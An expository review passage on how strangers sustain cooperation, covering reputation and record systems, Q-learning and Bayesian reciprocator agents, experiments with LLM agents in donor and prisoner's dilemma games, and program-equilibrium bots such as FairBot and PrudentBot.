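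In the donation game, defecting saves c but leads k future partners to each withhold b with probability q, and the two balance when q = c/(kb). With two observed actions and c = 1, q is 1/4 when b = 2 and 1/6 when b = 3. Punishing at this rate supports full cooperation, but less securely than in a defensive game. Since defecting always saves exactly c, agents have no more reason to punish a partner with two recorded defections than a partner with one. Many other patterns of punishment work equally well, and only universal defection is evolutionarily stable.

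Seeing one past action is enough to sustain cooperation in a defensive game only if g is less than 1. When partners see only one action, some of them cooperate even if it was a defection, and an agent that always defects earns 1 + g from each of them. In Duffy and Ochs's experiment, cooperation stayed low even when students saw their partner's last action. The students played a donation game in which g was exactly 1.

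Agents need much less patience to cooperate when they can see a partner's record. *Observations on Cooperation* includes a version of its model in which agents discount the future by a factor δ and see their partner's k most recent actions. Full cooperation is then possible in defensive and donation games if k is at least 2 and δ exceeds l/(l + 1). In a donation game, this threshold equals c/b, which is the same as for tit for tat between fixed partners and far below what contagion requires among 1,000 strangers.

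The result assumes that agents cannot fake their records and that commitment types are very rare. In the version with discounting, agents can also take their own history into account. For that version, Heller and Mohlin prove only that full cooperation fails in offensive games, and they suspect that partial cooperation could survive. Universal defection remains an equilibrium in every version, so a good record system makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

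### What the record should show

A record could also include what past opponents did to the partner. Heller and Mohlin compare four kinds of record. The first shows only the partner's own actions. The second shows whether each encounter ended in conflict, meaning anything other than mutual cooperation, but not who defected. The third shows both players' actions. The fourth shows the partner's action only when its opponent cooperated.

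The results also depend on whether the game is mild, meaning g is less than (l + 1)/2, or acute, meaning g is greater. A donation game is mild when c is less than half of b. The table shows whether agents that see at least two past encounters can sustain full cooperation.

| Game | Example (g, l) | Partner's actions | Conflicts | Both players' actions | Partner's actions against cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
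| Mild, defensive | 1, 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mild, offensive | 0.6, 0.4 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Acute, defensive | 2.5, 3 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Acute, offensive | 1, 0.5 | No | No | No | Yes |

A conflict damages the victim's record as well as the defector's. To deter defection, the expected number of future partners who punish it must be at least g/(l + 1), which is c/b in a donation game. Because two agents now have damaged records, each defection causes about twice that many new defections. If g/(l + 1) is above one half, defections multiply and cooperation breaks down.

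In an acute game, showing both players' actions does not solve this problem, even though agents can then see who defected. Agents must punish so often that most one-sided defections come from normal agents punishing someone, while mutual defections more often involve a commitment type. An agent therefore has more reason to expect defection from a partner seen in a mutual defection than from one seen defecting on a cooperator. As a result, defecting on a defector damages an agent's record, which is the same flaw that image scoring has.

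The fourth record works in every prisoner's dilemma because it doesn't show how an agent treated a defector, so punishing a defector doesn't affect the punisher's record. This achieves much the same as a standing rule, but nobody has to trace a chain of labels. Someone still has to establish who defected in each encounter. Heller and Mohlin included records of conflicts because that can be too difficult to verify.

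Evidence from experiments with people is limited. In the studies of donation-type games that Heller and Mohlin review, people who saw three to six of a partner's past actions typically cooperated 50 to 75 per cent of the time. Heller and Mohlin found only one experiment with an offensive game (g = 0.8, l = 0.4). People in it cooperated only 30 to 50 per cent of the time, although they saw ten past actions and some of the context of each. The lower rate fits the theory, but the experiments differed in other ways too. Heller and Mohlin knew of no experiments in which people saw records of conflicts or of both players' actions.

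### Learning agents with one observer per game

In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* (2026), Leung, Turrini and colleagues asked how much agents need to see to learn cooperation by trial and error. Their agents use Q-learning, as in Kasberger and colleagues' study. The payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 are those of a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, with 1 added to each payoff. In each round, every agent chooses a partner, who cannot refuse. Each of the two then decides whether to cooperate based on the last action it remembers the other taking.

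In the Observer Model, a randomly chosen third agent watches each game and remembers what both players did, so each agent sees two extra actions per round on average. Leung and colleagues ran 20 simulations with 30 agents. For the first 12,500 episodes, mutual cooperation was about as common as one-sided exploitation. Mutual cooperation then rose quickly, and after about 17,000 episodes it accounted for more than 90 per cent of outcomes. Most agents had learned a form of tit for tat that copies the partner's last remembered action, even if that action was against another agent.

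Without observers, exploitation became the most common outcome, and agents chose an average of only 1.5 different partners per episode, compared with 4.26 in the Observer Model. They kept returning to the same partners and did worse when those partners changed their behaviour. Leung and colleagues also tested populations of 20 to 50 agents. With 50 agents, mutual cooperation fell to about 85 per cent, but adding a second observer to each game brought it back above 90 per cent.

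Agents that experimented more learned faster, but their rate of mutual cooperation stayed below 80 per cent. More of them had become unconditional cooperators, which made the population more vulnerable to defectors, much as in Nowak and Sigmund's cycles.

These results do not carry over directly to random matching, because the agents could seek out cooperators and avoid defectors, and they recognised each other throughout. Leung and colleagues note that earlier learners of this kind ended up in mutual defection when matched at random. Their study shows that a little observation helps agents that can choose their partners, but not how much it would help agents that cannot.

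### Inferring what kind of agent a stranger is

The agents described so far count defections or copy the last action they remember. The Bayesian Reciprocator, which Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025), introduced, uses past actions to work out what its partner is trying to achieve. It values its own payoff plus each other player's payoff, weighted by how likely it thinks that player is to be a Bayesian Reciprocator too:

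U = own payoff + Σ (other player's payoff × probability that the player is of the same type).

In a donation game, helping therefore costs it c and is worth b times that probability. It helps when the probability exceeds c/b.

The reciprocator starts with a probability of 0.5 that a stranger is of its own type. It divides the rest among the other types in the competition, such as selfish agents, which value only their own payoff, and altruists, which value everyone's equally. After each action it observes, it updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule, according to how likely each type was to act that way. It also allows for mistakes, which happened 2.5 per cent of the time in most of the simulations.

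Suppose the only other types are selfish agents and altruists, with b = 3 and c = 1. If a stranger helps an unknown partner, the probability that it is a reciprocator rises from 50 to about 66 per cent. If it refuses, the probability falls below 5 per cent, well under the threshold of one third.

A refusal is much weaker evidence of selfishness if the other player had just refused to help, because a reciprocator might have done the same. To judge this, the observer has to estimate what the agent believed about its partner. Modelling an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs would be unmanageable, so Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues have players work out what someone would believe after seeing only what both players saw. Refusing to help a known selfish agent then does not make a player look selfish, as it would under image scoring. Helping such an agent makes a player look like an altruist,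 and a reciprocator stops helping a player it is sure is an altruist.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the strategy against selfish agents and altruists in evolving populations of ten. Every interaction was a new game with its own options, costs and benefits. At each step, a randomly chosen agent copied another, usually one with a high payoff, or occasionally switched to a random type.

When pairs interacted repeatedly in private, the reciprocator became the most common type if each pair played at least three games. In the version closest to random matching, no two players met more than once, but the whole population sometimes saw an interaction. Selfish agents won unless this happened often enough for reciprocators to win instead. When everyone saw every interaction, reciprocators still did best even when more than 20 per cent of actions went wrong. They were more sensitive to errors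 of perception, and selfish agents took over when 7.5 per cent of observations were wrong. These errors give players different beliefs, while each player assumes that the others saw the same thing.

The reciprocator also beat tit for tat and other well-known strategies under most conditions in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with populations of 100. Fixed pairs played those games, so the results are weaker evidence about cooperation between strangers.

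The design favours the reciprocator because the reciprocator's list of possible types always includes every type in the competition, whereas an agent in an open market may meet programs that nobody anticipated. The method can also require a lot of computation when different players see different interactions. In the worst case, an agent must keep separate beliefs for every possible group of observers. With N players there are 2^N groups, which is 1,024 for ten players and more than a billion for 30.

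Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues assume that what each player values is private, so a reciprocator can learn about a stranger only from what the stranger has done. When it meets a new agent, it has only its initial guess, whereas an agent that can read source code can learn the stranger's strategy before the stranger acts.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can fake a reciprocator's behaviour without adopting it. That is plausible for the types they tested, but a program could behave exactly like a reciprocator when little is at stake and defect once the stakes are high enough. Its actions in low-stakes interactions would not reveal this, though its code might. However, inferring a strategy from past actions relies on what the agent actually did and does not require its owner to disclose anything.

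## Language-model agents paired with strangers

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues designed the Bayesian Reciprocator for the kind of game it plays. An LLM agent instead reads the rules in ordinary language, and its choices depend on its training and prompt as well as the payoffs. Researchers cannot predict from theory alone how such agents will treat strangers, so they have tested the agents in games.

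### Ten generations of a donor game

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tests whether LLM agents develop indirect reciprocity. Twelve agents start with 10 units each and play 12 rounds. In each round they form random pairs of one donor and one recipient. The donor gives up as many units as it likes, and the recipient gets twice that number. Donors become recipients in the next round. According to the prompt, the goal is to finish with as many units as possible, and the best half of the agents will survive.

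Before deciding how much to give, the donor sees how many units the recipient has and what share of its holdings the recipient gave away in the previous round. It also sees what the agent that received that gift had given one round earlier, and so on for up to three steps. Some pairs must meet more than once over the 12 rounds, because with 12 agents and alternating roles each agent has only six possible partners, although Vallinder and Hughes write that no agent meets the same partner twice. These repeat meetings probably matter little, because the donor's prompt doesn't list its past encounters.

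Each agent writes its strategy in one sentence at the start of a generation. The six richest agents survive, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores before writing their own. Vallinder and Hughes ran this process for ten generations, five times each with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. Every agent in a run used the same model. The developers have since replaced these 2024 models.

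If everyone always gave everything away, agents would finish with 30,720 units on average. In *Claude Cooperates!*, the host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, interviewing Vallinder and Hughes, put Claude's result at roughly 3,000 to 5,000 units, Gemini's at a couple of hundred and GPT-4o's at close to zero. The chart of GPT-4o's runs in the conference version, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2025), goes up to only 40 units.

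These totals exaggerate the differences in generosity, because holdings compound from round to round. If every agent always gave the same share of its holdings, the average agent would finish with about 19 units at 10 per cent, 170 at 40 per cent, 390 at 50 per cent and 3,500 at 75 per cent. Claude agents finished about as rich as if they had always given 75 per cent, and Gemini agents as if they had always given a little over 40 per cent.

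Claude's success also varied between runs. Cooperation grew in three of the five runs, where first-generation agents gave 50, 53 and 54 per cent on average, but failed in the two where they gave 44 and 47 per cent. Vallinder and Hughes suspect there is a threshold below which a society ends in mutual defection, but five runs are very little evidence for one.

### What made Claude's agents more generous

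Agents in this experiment compete for survival with others in the same society, so giving more helps an agent survive only if later donors reward it. Readers can check whether donors would do so by reading the strategies that Vallinder and Hughes published.

An agent that gives one unit less keeps that unit, but the next donor to meet it sees this and may give less in return. The agent loses two units for each unit that donor holds back. If the two agents have similar holdings, giving less leaves the agent worse off when the donor puts a weight of more than one half on the recipient's last gift. In all three published examples from Claude's first generation, donors average three past gifts, so the recipient's own gift has a weight of only one third. In the three examples from the tenth generation, its weight is between 76 and 90 per cent, so strategies like these would make giving less unprofitable.

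These formulas share the main flaw of image scoring. If they count the earlier gifts at all, they give them a positive weight, so an agent that refuses to help a stingy partner loses twice, once for its own refusal and again for its partner's stinginess. Hughes said in the interview that, in preliminary tests, Claude agents seemed to treat a donor who had punished a defector no better than one who had simply defected.

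Yet the longer record did help. When donors saw only the recipient's last gift, cooperation rose less among Claude agents, and the increase that some Gemini runs had shown disappeared. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that the extra steps may allow more complex norms or may show donors how generous the population is in general. The second explanation fits the published formulas and the preliminary tests better.

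Selection may not have caused the rise in generosity. In the most successful Claude run, more generous agents had the advantage in six of the ten generations, which is little better than chance. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. So the trend could come from how each model rewrites advice. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that they cannot rule this out, because the experiment had no comparison group without selection.

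### Costly punishment

In a second version of the game, donors could also punish recipients by spending x units to take 2x units away from them. Average holdings rose for Claude, fell sharply for Gemini and changed little for GPT-4o. Gemini agents punished in 14.29 per cent of encounters, GPT-4o agents in 1.65 per cent and Claude agents in 0.06 per cent.

Gemini's losses are easy to explain because each punishment destroys three times the units spent on it. Claude's gains are harder to explain because its agents punished in only 0.06 per cent of encounters, or about four times in roughly 7,200 encounters across five runs. The threat of punishment alone may have changed what agents did, or the sentence in the prompt reminding them that others might punish them could have made them more generous by itself. The gains could also be due to chance, since results varied so much between runs.

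### Newer models with changing partners

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had mostly newer models play against each other. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, Qwen3-30B and, as an older comparison, GPT-4o. Every model was instructed to maximise its own points. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in total, although each combination of players and rules ran only three times.

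The models played four games. The first was a prisoner's dilemma equivalent to the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. The second was a three-player public goods game, in which each player decides whether to contribute to a shared pot. The third was a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. The fourth was the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a price and the one with the lower price gets a bonus at the other's expense.

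When the models played a game only once, the newer ones defected almost every time, with or without reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed about 20 per cent of the time.

Tewolde and colleagues then added mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players. Under repetition, the same players met again with probability 0.8 after each round and saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, play continued with the same probability, but players changed partners at random every round. They saw either the new partner's recent encounters or those encounters plus the histories of its earlier partners. Under mediation, players could let a third party choose for them according to a published plan. Under contracts, they could agree on payments that depended on each player's actions.

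The table gives average payoffs across the four games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Equal shares of all six models | After selection by payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.321 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, earlier partners' records added | 0.227 | Not calculated |
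| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Changing partners removed about 45 to 60 per cent of the gain from repetition. The size of the drop is uncertain because the scores for repetition and for the simpler record each have a margin of about 0.14. Theory does not explain the drop. Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of these mechanisms can support full cooperation in equilibrium if players are patient enough, and show that a continuation probability of 0.8 is enough in these games.

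The models' responses to their partners' records help explain the failure. They punished defection, defecting 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners that had defected in the last round. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet, so an agent gained little by cooperating to earn a good record.

Cooperation under reputation also tended to fall when Tewolde and colleagues showed the models more rounds of history or made further rounds more likely. More history may have been hard for the models to use, but a higher chance of future rounds should have encouraged cooperation. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that the models could understand a contract's effect on their incentives more easily than a list of past encounters. He also notes that players could vote on a mediator or a contract but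 had no way to agree on how to judge a record. A different reputation system might therefore do better.

In their written reasoning, the models almost never considered how easy a strategy would be for others to understand. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 check that reasoning for 15 kinds of justification, including this one.

### What selection by payoff does

Tewolde and colleagues estimated the effects of selection by applying replicator dynamics to the average payoffs of each match-up. The simulation started with equal shares of all six models and ran for 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, selection eliminated the more cooperative GPT-4o and brought payoffs even closer to those of universal defection. Selection brought payoffs close to those of full cooperation under repetition, mediation and contracts.

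When games were repeated, this happened because the less cooperative models did badly once others had adjusted. Against the final population, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B earned only 0.64 and 0.62, while Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning earned 0.97. Early success also did not always last. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B fell from the second-highest payoff at the start to the second-lowest at the end.

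The near-perfect score for repetition applies only to partners that stay together. Tewolde and colleagues could not run the same calculation for reputation, because a model's payoff doesn't come from separate match-ups when partners change. So their results do not show whether selection would help or harm cooperation between strangers.

Selection was also limited to the same six models, none of which was designed to exploit the others. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, so a different starting population could end up there. In the larger groups that Willis and colleagues simulated, selection favoured selfish instructions.

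### When most matches last one round

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments and varied how long partners could expect to stay together. The LLM agents made almost 32,000 decisions in total. Most tournaments started with 24 agents: two copies each of ten classic strategies (such as tit for tat), one Google model and one OpenAI model. Every agent played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against every other agent, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. After each of five phases, strategies with higher scores per move gained copies and those with lower scores lost them.

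With these payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half. Payne and Alloui-Cros ended matches after each round with probability 10, 25 or 75 per cent. Cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium at 10 and 25 per cent but not at 75 per cent, where a match lasts 1.3 rounds on average. This makes the 75 per cent case the closest of the three to an encounter between strangers who know nothing about each other.

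| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

At 75 per cent, GPT-4o mini died out after two phases. The final population was 16 copies of Gemini and eight of suspicious tit for tat, which begins by defecting. In matches this short, an agent that defects first behaves much like one that always defects, so the outcome matches the replicator equation's prediction for unconditional strategies. GPT-4o mini cooperated almost unconditionally, although it was told to maximise its score and given the probability that the match would end.

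The two models' average scores over the tournament were nearly equal, at 2.21 points per move for Gemini and 2.17 for GPT-4o mini. This is probably because GPT-4o mini played only in the early phases, when it could still meet other cooperators, while Gemini also played in the last two phases, when almost everyone defected.

At 25 per cent, the population with these two models did not change in five phases. Payne and Alloui-Cros rounded the number of copies to whole agents, which weakens this as evidence of stability, because a strategy with two copies needed a score about 12 per cent above average to gain a third. They also ran each tournament only once, so it is unclear how much of the outcome was chance.

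### Familiar games, prompts and copies of one model

LLMs are trained on many texts about the prisoner's dilemma, so they may repeat textbook advice instead of working out what to do. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memory was of limited use in their tournaments, because matches ended at random and the models faced opponents that the literature does not describe, including other LLMs. They see Gemini's shift to defection as evidence of reasoning. But defecting when a game is unlikely to continue is also textbook advice, so a model repeating that advice would have done the same. GPT-4o mini was presumably trained on similar texts and did the opposite, which suggests that knowledge of the literature does not determine how a model plays.

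A game's familiarity matters most when researchers apply the results to real tasks. The models in *CoopEval* did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect this may be because the game is simple or appears often in training text. An assistant deciding how heavily to use a shared online service gets no payoff table, and it may not recognise the situation as a dilemma. The experiments test whether a model cooperates once someone has described the problem in game-theoretic terms.

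Prompts can also change the results. Vallinder said in the interview that the models cooperated readily when he explicitly told them to. Milder hints, such as a reminder that others might return the favour, had surprisingly little effect on GPT-4o. Giving every GPT-4o agent a cooperative personality raised cooperation a great deal, but he never saw it increase from one generation to the next, whereas it had with Claude. These tests were informal, but they suggest that a model's level of cooperation depends heavily on the prompt, while the trend across generations may depend more on the model.

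Hughes replied that users will mostly give agents selfish goals, such as making as much money as possible, so those are the prompts worth testing. He doubted that a general instruction to cooperate would solve the problem, since what counts as cooperative depends on the situation. His point about users' goals is a good reason to study selfish prompts, but it doesn't show that another selfish prompt would give the same result. Vallinder and Hughes did not systematically compare wordings.

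The societies also consisted of copies of one model, which are strangers only in that they have not met. Copies start with similar ideas about how much to give and how to read a record, so a generous agent is likely to meet other generous agents. Their strategies differ only because of randomness in the model's output and the advice they read. An open market would also contain agents from other developers, including some that never cooperate.

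*CoopEval* partly answers this objection by mixing models, and it found low cooperation when partners changed. Payne and Alloui-Cros also mixed models from three developers in one tournament, along with a Bayesian strategy and a random one. All three models cooperated more than 92 per cent of the time, but they played repeated matches with a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round.

Vallinder also described one unpublished run of the donor game that started with four agents from each of his three models. Its agents finished only slightly richer than agents in GPT-4o-only runs, and their holdings declined a little over the generations. He thought the GPT-4o agents had first benefited from the others' generosity, and that the others had then become less generous. He expected one or two GPT-4o agents to do badly in an established Claude society, because Claude agents give little to those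 who have given little, but he had not tested this.

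## Programs that read each other's source code

Two programs that can read each other's code before they act can cooperate even if they meet only once and neither has a history.

### The program game

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code as input and returns "cooperate" or "defect", and the players get the payoffs for those actions. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game. In Daniel Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld, a computer scientist, gives the example of a charity that publishes the code of the AI system managing its donations.

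R. Preston McAfee in 1984, J. V. Howard in 1988 and Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004 each described a program that cooperates if its partner's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. This program makes cooperation an equilibrium of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot.

Suppose one owner submits CliqueBot in a donation game. If the other owner submits it too, both programs cooperate and each owner earns b − c. If the other owner submits anything else, CliqueBot defects, and the most that owner can earn is 0. So when both submit CliqueBot, neither gains by switching. Defecting still earns more against any fixed action, but the owners are choosing programs, and switching programs also changes what the partner does.

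### Secret handshakes and exact copies

In 1990, the economist Arthur Robson described a related mechanism that he called the secret handshake. In a randomly matched population of defectors, a few mutants send a signal that the others do not use. The mutants cooperate with anyone who sends it and defect against everyone else. If mutants make up a share x of the population and the signal is free, a mutant earns (b − c)x and a defector earns 0, so the mutants spread from any starting share.

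Their advantage lasts until a mimic appears that sends the signal and then defects. The mimic still receives help from the honest mutants, and it saves c in every encounter with an agent that sends the signal. It therefore earns more than the honest mutants do, and the population returns to defection.

CliqueBot resembles a handshake in which the signal is the whole program. A mimic would need code identical to CliqueBot's, so it would cooperate too. Checking only part of the code does not give the same protection. Oesterheld told Filan about an early tournament, around 2014, in which many programs looked for a particular word in their partner's code. As he remembered it, the winning program contained such words and defected anyway.

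A different weakness of exact matching is that two designers who have never spoken will almost never write the same text. Two CliqueBots will defect on each other if one contains an extra space, or if one says "if the programs match, cooperate; otherwise defect" and the other says "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". An agent that does useful work also has far more code than CliqueBot, and its developer may change that code every week.

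If a population splits into ten equally large groups, each with its own version of CliqueBot, only one encounter in ten ends in cooperation. When the groups differ in size, members of each earn on average (b − c) times their group's share of the population. Selection then favours the largest group, even if its program differs from the others only by a space, and a newly written version has almost no partners to cooperate with. A designer could add a list of approved programs, but someone would have to vet each one in advance. Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that could determine, without such a list, whether an unfamiliar program was worth cooperating with.

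### How two FairBots come to cooperate

Their simplest answer is FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its partner will cooperate with it and defects otherwise. It looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express statements about what programs do. If these axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

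The outcome is less obvious when FairBot meets another FairBot. If two programs tried to predict each other by running each other's code, the first would run the second, which would run the first, and neither would finish. A search for proofs seems to have the same problem, since each FairBot's action depends on what it can prove about the other. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that they put a version of this puzzle to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. After about five minutes of discussion, around 95 per cent expected the search to fail and the programs to defect.

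The two programs cooperate because of a theorem that the logician M. H. Löb published in 1955. By this theorem, a system of axioms that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. A consistent system cannot prove that sentence for every P, because it would then have proved that its own axioms never lead to a contradiction, which Kurt Gödel showed no consistent system of this kind can do. The theorem therefore helps only when there is some special reason why a proof of P would make P true, and FairBot's code provides such a reason.

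Call the two programs FairBot 1 and FairBot 2. Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and B the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1.

1. By FairBot 1's code, if B is provable, then A is true. By FairBot 2's code, if A is provable, then B is true.
2. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable separately.
3. By step 1, both would then be true. So if "A and B" is provable, "A and B" is true.
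4. Peano arithmetic can prove the sentence in step 3, so by Löb's theorem it can prove "A and B".
5. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and both cooperate.

These steps don't require the two programs to have the same text. The programs can be written in different programming languages, and Barasz and colleagues show that they can even search for proofs in different formal systems, if those systems have enough in common.

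The result depends on what the programs try to prove. Critch and colleagues consider a variant of FairBot that cooperates unless it can prove that its partner will defect. This variant seems friendlier than FairBot because it never defects on a cooperator. But two copies of it defect on each other, by the same argument with "defect" in place of "cooperate". In both cases, the two copies end up doing what they try to prove, so a designer has to make the program look for a proof of cooperation.

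### PrudentBot and the table of outcomes

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a waste, because CooperateBot would cooperate even if FairBot defected. They argue that many things behave like CooperateBot and that nobody feels obliged to repay them. Their deliberately silly example is a cold virus that could have made its host much sicker but did not.

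A more practical concern is that CooperateBots can let defectors spread in a population of FairBots. CooperateBots earn b − c there, like everyone else, so their share can grow by chance. Once it exceeds 1 − c/b, a DefectBot, which always defects, earns more by exploiting them than a FairBot earns in total, so DefectBots can spread. Unconditional helpers had much the same effect in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations.

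PrudentBot avoids this with a second test. It cooperates only if it can prove both that its partner will cooperate with it and that its partner would defect against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it.

FairBot passes both tests. It defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. But if the axioms of Peano arithmetic contradicted each other, they would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. To prove that FairBot defects, PrudentBot therefore has to assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove about itself. So PrudentBot runs its second test in a stronger system that includes this assumption. The rest of the argument is the same as for two FairBots, and it also works for two PrudentBots. If both tests used only Peano arithmetic, PrudentBot could not cooperate with itself.

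For each pairing of these programs, the table gives the row program's action (C or D), the column program's action and, in brackets, the row program's payoff when b = 3 and c = 1.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C, C (2) | C, D (−1) | C, C (2) | C, D (−1) |
| DefectBot | D, C (3) | D, D (0) | D, D (0) | D, D (0) |
| FairBot | C, C (2) | D, D (0) | C, C (2) | C, C (2) |
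| PrudentBot | D, C (3) | D, D (0) | C, C (2) | C, C (2) |

In every column, PrudentBot earns at least as much as any other program. Under random matching, it therefore does at least as well as the others in any mixture of the four, as long as searching for proofs doesn't reduce its payoff. It drives out CooperateBot, which leaves DefectBot with no program to exploit. Once those two are gone, FairBot and PrudentBot earn the same, so they can coexist.

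PrudentBot has to check how its partner acts toward a third program. Barasz and colleagues proved that a program of this type cannot cooperate with FairBot and defect on CooperateBot if it checks only how its partner acts toward the program itself. FairBot and CooperateBot both provably cooperate with such a program, so it cannot tell them apart.

PrudentBot's advantage also depends on which other programs are around. For any two proof-based programs of this type that ever act differently, there is a third that cooperates with the first and defects on the second, so none of them is best against every partner. Barasz and colleagues doubt that such third programs would arise naturally. Oesterheld is less sure that exploiting CooperateBot is wise. An owner who understands program games might choose at random between CooperateBot and a program that cooperates only with those that cooperate with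 CooperateBot. A program that defects on CooperateBot would then lose the other program's cooperation. In an actual tournament, Oesterheld would still try to exploit CooperateBots, because he expects most of them to come from people who have not thought much about the game.

### Proofs of limited length

FairBot as defined above cannot run on a computer, because no algorithm can decide for every statement whether it has a proof. DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") checks only proofs of up to k characters and defects unless one of them proves that the other program cooperates. In 2019, Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Critch and colleagues use it to show that two DupocBots cooperate if both of their limits are large enough, even if the limits differ.

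A proof limit of ten characters would be too short even to prove that DefectBot defects, but a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, should be ample. Search time is a bigger problem, because the simplest DupocBot tries every possible string in alphabetical order, and a 50-character alphabet gives about 10^34 strings of just 20 characters. The theorem holds for any search order, though, so both programs could try the proof of mutual cooperation first and finish in a tiny fraction of a second. This requires their designers to share some conventions, which brings back a little of the coordination that CliqueBot needed. Critch and colleagues expected that DupocBots with realistic proof-search software could cooperate on an ordinary computer, but they left the question open.

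Because of its limit on proof length, DupocBot also defects on a cooperative partner if the partner's code is so tangled that no short proof of cooperation exists. This rewards owners who write programs whose cooperation is easy to verify. Critch and colleagues ask under what conditions a population that includes DupocBots would evolve until every agent rewarded such programs, but they do not answer the question.

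PrudentBot is harder to restrict to proofs of limited length. Barasz and colleagues wrote that all their results carry over to such proofs. Critch and colleagues were not convinced that existing results in logic were enough to show this, and in 2022 they listed a limited version of PrudentBot as an open problem.

### Simulation instead of proof

Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, compares proof-based programs with the ε-grounded FairBot, which he proposed in 2019. The FairBot cooperates with a small probability ε without reading its partner's code. Otherwise, it runs its partner's program on its own code and copies the result.

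When two of these programs meet, the first usually runs the second, which usually runs the first again, and so on. Each step has a probability ε of ending the chain with cooperation. Every earlier program then copies that action, so both players always cooperate. The chain has (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average, which is 19 when ε is 5 per cent and 99 when it is 1 per cent.

An owner facing this program might still prefer to defect if ε is large. If the owner's program cooperates with probability p, the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. Raising p from 0 to 1 therefore lowers the owner's payoff by c and adds (1 − ε)b. Full cooperation is a best response when ε is at most 1 − c/b, which is one half for b = 2 and c = 1. Oesterheld's payoffs are equivalent to b = 3 and c = 1, which gives his limit of two thirds.

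Unlike FairBot, this program loses a little to defectors. DefectBot earns εb from it on average, or 0.15 when ε is 5 per cent and b = 3, compared with 2 for a partner that cooperates. A smaller ε reduces this loss but lengthens the chain. Filan called the repeated simulation wasteful, since a proof takes the same effort however small ε is. Oesterheld replied that a program could first analyse its partner's code, predict how the chain would end and skip most of the steps.

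Simulation is useful for AI agents because a program can run its partner's code without analyzing it. The ε-grounded FairBot is also much easier to write than a proof searcher.

### When the two designers chose different methods

Oesterheld showed that proof-based programs, such as DupocBot, cooperate with simulation-based programs, such as the ε-grounded FairBot. If a FairBot could cooperate only with other proof-based programs, strangers would still be divided into groups that do not cooperate with each other.

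- If DupocBot cooperates, so does the ε-grounded FairBot, because it either cooperates at once or copies DupocBot.
- If DupocBot can prove that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, then DupocBot cooperates.
- So if there is a proof that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, it does cooperate. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof, and both programs cooperate.

This argument omits the limit on proof length, as Oesterheld does for most of the paper. The result also covers a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my partner cooperates". Any two of these programs form a program equilibrium in which both cooperate, whereas CliqueBot cooperates with none of them.

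PrudentBot must be modified to join the group. The original requires its partner to defect against DefectBot with certainty, and the ε-grounded FairBot fails this test because it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld's version requires only that the partner defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If ε is 5 per cent, θ can be at most 95 per cent. If θ is higher, PrudentBot always defects and its partner cooperates only 5 per cent of the time. Two designers who choose ε and θ independently could therefore write programs that fail to cooperate.

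### Groups of three or more

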